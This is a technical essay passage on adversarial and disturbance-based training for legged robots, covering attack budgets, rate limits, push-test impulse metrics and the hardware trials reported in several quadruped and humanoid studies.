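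A disturbance can be small and still unrealistic if it changes too fast. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, therefore limited both the size and the rate of change of their attacks on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their main target was a walking controller that a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. The adversary could change each quantity by at most a tenth of its maximum per control step of 0.02 seconds:

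| What the adversary alters | Range | Largest change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded forward and sideways speed | ±0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s |
| Robot's estimate of its orientation | ±3° | 0.3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N | 1.5 N |

Shi and colleagues chose the ranges from experience with robots in the field. The range for orientation matches a motion-capture measurement, in which the error in the robot's own orientation estimate peaked at almost 3° as it crossed a flat indoor floor.

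The rate limit has the same form as the one in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, where the adversary alters physical parameters. Here, a force needs 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, to swing from −15 to +15 N. The adversary can alternate faster, but only with weaker forces. If it switches between raising and lowering the force every 0.1 seconds, the force can swing only between about −3.75 and +3.75 N.

Shi and colleagues also penalise abrupt attacks, because adversaries otherwise learn to jump between the two ends of their range. The penalty is

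$$\lambda\prod_i\|\theta_i\|_\infty,$$

where $\theta_i$ contains the weights of the adversary network's $i$-th layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The product is an upper bound on how sharply the network's output can respond to a change in its input. It discourages sudden reactions to small changes in the robot's state, whereas the rate limit rules out large changes from one step to the next whatever the cause.

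These limits keep the attacks plausible, but the adversary also needs a suitable reward. When it was rewarded only for minimising the protagonist's reward, it learned to make the robot walk inefficiently and miss its commanded speed, but not fall. Rewarding the adversary for falls, tilting, shaking and excessive joint torques produced attacks that toppled the robot.

False commands and orientation errors together were enough to topple both the real and the simulated robot. Scaling the orientation errors down to 2° made the attack fail in both cases. In simulation, no single type of attack succeeded within its range, but every combination of two types did. A designer who measures a safe limit for each disturbance separately can therefore still set a budget that the robot cannot withstand when disturbances coincide.

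### What retraining on the attacks changed

Shi and colleagues then continued training the competition controller, with a 5 per cent probability that it would face the learned adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept this probability low because frequent attacks easily make the robot fall, which can lead it to learn over-conservative behaviour.

A new adversary failed to topple the robot under the retrained controller, even with the range of orientation errors widened to 5°. Retraining caused no noticeable loss of nominal performance. Across four types of terrain, the average speed error changed by at most 0.008 m/s. The average joint torque fell by 1.76 Nm on rough ground and changed by less than 0.5 Nm on the other three. The experiments tested only one proportion of adversarial training, 5 per cent, so they do not show how much the controller could have tolerated.

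An adversary's budget also includes the directions in which it may push. In a simpler experiment, Shi and colleagues let the adversary push the robot's body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis, but only towards one side. They retrained the robot against these attacks and then allowed pushes to both sides. A new adversary toppled the robot by pushing in the previously forbidden direction. In a longer version, one round of retraining improved resistance to pushes to the left, and a second round against a new adversary did the same for pushes to the right.

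Where the adversary applies force matters too, as it did in RARL. In these experiments, forces on the body imitate shoves and payloads, and forces on the feet imitate stumbles and slips.

### Attacking a humanoid only at vulnerable moments

An adversary that attacks at every step gives a walking robot no stable moments, which few real environments do. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, let the adversary choose when to attack and charged it for each step in which it did. It maximises

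$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat R_t\Big]-\lambda\sum_t b_t,$$

where $\hat R_t$ rewards it for destabilising the robot, $b_t$ is 1 if it attacks at step $t$ and 0 if it does not, and $\lambda$ is the charge. Unlike the disturbance prices discussed earlier, this charge does not depend on the attack's size. It gives the adversary a reason to skip steps but no reason to attack gently, so a cap must still limit the size.

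The adversary can falsify the robot's readings of its own motion and its map of the terrain. It can also alter the commanded joint positions, the joint torques and the gains of the joint controllers, which determine how strongly the motors correct an error. In one example, the adversary did not attack while the robot was on the flat floor before a staircase, then attacked a few times just as the robot approached the first step.

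Zhang and colleagues trained protagonists at four strength levels, which multiplied the permitted range by 1 to 4. As the level rose, protagonists attacked constantly lost nominal performance faster than those attacked selectively, and fell below protagonists trained with random disturbances. Frequent attacks can therefore make a protagonist over-conservative even when the cap is the same.

The charge also needed tuning. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced the number of attacks and improved the protagonist. Raising it further, to 10, made attacks so rare that the protagonist got worse. The experiments do not include an adversary that attacks just as often but at random moments. That comparison would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing vulnerable moments and how much from attacking less.

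### Payloads and motor torque

Some disturbances have a known size before training begins. A payload of mass $m$ that the robot accelerates upwards at $a$ pulls on its hand with the force

$$F=m(g+a),$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². A 4 kg weight at rest pulls with 39 N. If the hand accelerates upwards at 5 m/s² during a stride, the pull rises to 59 N. A cap based only on the payload's weight would miss the extra force.

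The motors set another limit. *FALCON* (2025), a method for humanoids that handle objects, has no learned adversary. It raises the external forces gradually during training while respecting the torque limits of the joints. The general relation between a force $F$ on the hand and the joint torques comes from mechanics:

$$|\tau_0+J^{\mathsf T}F|\le\tau_{\max},$$

where $\tau_0$ is the torque the joints need without the external force, and the Jacobian $J$ describes how the hand moves when each joint turns. Suppose a shoulder motor can deliver 25 Nm and needs 5 Nm to hold up a stretched arm. If the hand is 0.4 metres from the shoulder, the motor can support a downward force of up to (25 − 5)/0.4 = 50 N. If the arm is bent so that the distance is 0.2 metres and holding it takes 3 Nm, the limit rises to 110 N. A fixed cap of 50 N would be safe for the shoulder in both postures but needlessly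 low in the second.

Motor torque is only one constraint, as the linear examples showed with a cap that became untenable before it reached the motors' strength. A humanoid can also tip over while its motors have torque to spare. A rigid 33 kg robot with the edge of its foot 0.1 metres from its centre line starts to tip if a sideways push at a height of 0.7 metres exceeds

$$\frac{33\times9.81\times0.1}{0.7}\approx46\text{ N}.$$

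A robot that steps or swings its arms can survive more, so this figure is a limit for standing still and not for walking.

*ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also trained a humanoid without a learned adversary. The robot learned to walk undisturbed for 15,000 iterations, then trained for another 20,000 with increasing forces of up to 40 N on its torso and hands. Its controller also received a running estimate of the outside forces, calculated from a physical model of the robot. In simulated tests with constant forces of up to 60 N on the torso, this controller kept its speed and direction better than one with the same training but no estimate. Controllers trained with the same budget can therefore tolerate different forces, depending on what they can sense.

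The advantage applies mainly to slow forces because the estimate is smoothed twice. With the published settings, a force that cycles five times per second appears in the estimate at less than 1 per cent of its true size, while one with a ten-second cycle appears at about 98 per cent. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate lags behind sudden pushes. So a 40 N force that varies quickly is a harder test for this controller than a 40 N payload.

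### From a measured push to a cap

Payloads and sensor errors tell a designer what the robot will meet. A push test measures what it can survive. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, apply sudden pushes to a simulated humanoid from the front, the back and both sides. Each push changes the robot's velocity by $\Delta v$, which corresponds to an impulse of

$$J=m\,\Delta v.$$

They raise $\Delta v$ from 1.5 to 4.5 m/s in steps of 0.5. Their figures imply a robot mass of 33 kg, so each step adds 16.5 newton-seconds (N·s) of impulse. $J_{80}$ is the largest impulse at which the robot stays up in more than 80 per cent of trials, averaged over the four directions.

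The "adversarial" in the method's name refers to a second network that compares the robot's forces and momentum with reference examples. It does not disturb the robot. All four methods in the comparison trained with the same schedule of pushes:

| Training method | $J_{80}$ | Success at 99 N·s |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 49.5 N·s | 5.5% |
| Direct reward for matching reference forces and momentum | 66.0 N·s | 14.1% |
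| Second network compares joint movements (AMP) | 99.0 N·s | 73.4% |
| Second network compares forces and momentum (ADP) | 115.5 N·s | 91.4% |

AMP's two results conflict. Its success rate at 99 N·s is 73.4 per cent, below the 80 per cent that the definition requires, so its $J_{80}$ should be at most 82.5 N·s if both figures come from the same trials. The table also shows that $J_{80}$ depends on the controller as well as the robot, because it more than doubles between controllers on the same robot.

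Lee and colleagues use $J_{80}$ to compare finished controllers. None of the legged-robot studies discussed here uses such a measurement to set an adversary's cap, so how a designer could do it is my inference. The impulse of a steady push is its force times its duration, so 115.5 N·s could come from 578 N for 0.2 seconds, 231 N for 0.5 seconds or 116 N for one second. These pushes are not equally difficult, because the robot can react during a long one, but the calculation gives a starting point for the cap.

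A force cap alone would let the adversary push again before the robot had recovered. At 231 N it could deliver 115.5 N·s every half-second, while the ADP controller took about 2.5 seconds to recover from a push of 99 N·s. The designer could also limit the total impulse in any 2.5 seconds, for example to half of $J_{80}$, or about 58 N·s. That would allow 231 N for a quarter of a second, followed by a pause. Steady loads would need a separate limit, because a 40 N payload exceeds this one, delivering 100 N·s in 2.5 seconds, without necessarily threatening the robot's balance.

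A cap at the full $J_{80}$ would probably be too high at the start of training, because a learned adversary times its pushes to do the most harm and the test does not. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, four standard push tests with up to 100 N per axis never toppled a robot running a simple walking controller in 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary with the same maximum toppled it every time. Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics managed to topple the robot when given five minutes each.

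Shi and colleagues also measured tolerance by training an adversary to attack at many force limits, then lowering the limit until the protagonist withstood it. The resulting limit is in the same units as the cap and includes the effect of timing. A designer could begin training with the cap slightly below that limit, repeat the measurement after each round and raise the cap as the protagonist improves. Measuring a separate limit for each direction would reveal weaknesses that an average could hide. A robot that always survives attacks from three directions but survives those from the fourth only once in five trials still averages 80 per cent.

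Some push tests report an average instead of a limit. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, trained a quadruped with a schedule of disturbances from six directions. It survived 77.29 per cent of trials over a grid of disturbances, against 50.35 per cent for the model-based controller it started from. The average is useful for comparing the two controllers, but adding milder disturbances to the grid would raise it without making either controller more robust. To set a cap, a designer would need the survival rate at each disturbance strength.

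### What the hardware trials compared

The humanoid trials by Zhang and colleagues offer the clearest comparison on a real robot. They tested a controller trained with random disturbances and one trained with selective attacks, running each 20 times on every terrain:

| Terrain | Random disturbances | Selective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
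| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The improvements on slopes and stairs are probably too large to be due to chance. On the other terrains, the difference is only three or four runs out of 20, although all five results differ in the same direction. In a separate test, the controller trained with selective attacks completed a 48-second dance, while the other lost its balance after 26 seconds.

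Other trials show that a controller works on a real robot but don't measure how much the adversary contributed. Long and colleagues' project page shows their robot withstanding hits from 3 kg and 5 kg balls, an adult's pushes and a pull on its leg while it climbs stairs. The captions give the balls' masses but not their speeds, so readers cannot calculate the impulses or compare them with the 100 N cap. The greased-floor trial compares the learned controller with the robot's built-in one, which differs in far more than its training disturbances.

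Shi and colleagues tested their competition controller on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, before and after retraining it. The original quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one reacted more robustly. This comparison better isolates the effect of retraining, but extra training with random disturbances alone might have brought some of the same gain. Lyu and colleagues attached weights of 1, 2 and 4 kg to one of the robot's hands and ran each controller three times at each weight and speed. Their controller drifted less to the side than its baseline, but neither had trained against an adversary. In the *ADP* study, a person pushed the real robot by hand, and Lee and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not a measurement.

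Neither these hardware comparisons nor the earlier quadrotor flights varied the budget while keeping the rest of the training the same. LiRA's four-legged robot became less stable when training continued with stronger disturbances, but the amount of training changed too. To find out whether 100 N was a good choice for their quadruped, Long and colleagues would have to train it at 50, 100 and 150 N and apply the same measured pushes to each trained policy.

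Comparing two budgets on a real robot would take many runs. If a controller trained with one budget succeeded 90 per cent of the time and a controller trained with the other 80 per cent, 20 runs of each would typically give about 18 and 16 successes, a gap that chance could easily produce. Detecting the true difference four times out of five would take about 200 runs per controller, and every fall would risk damaging the robot.
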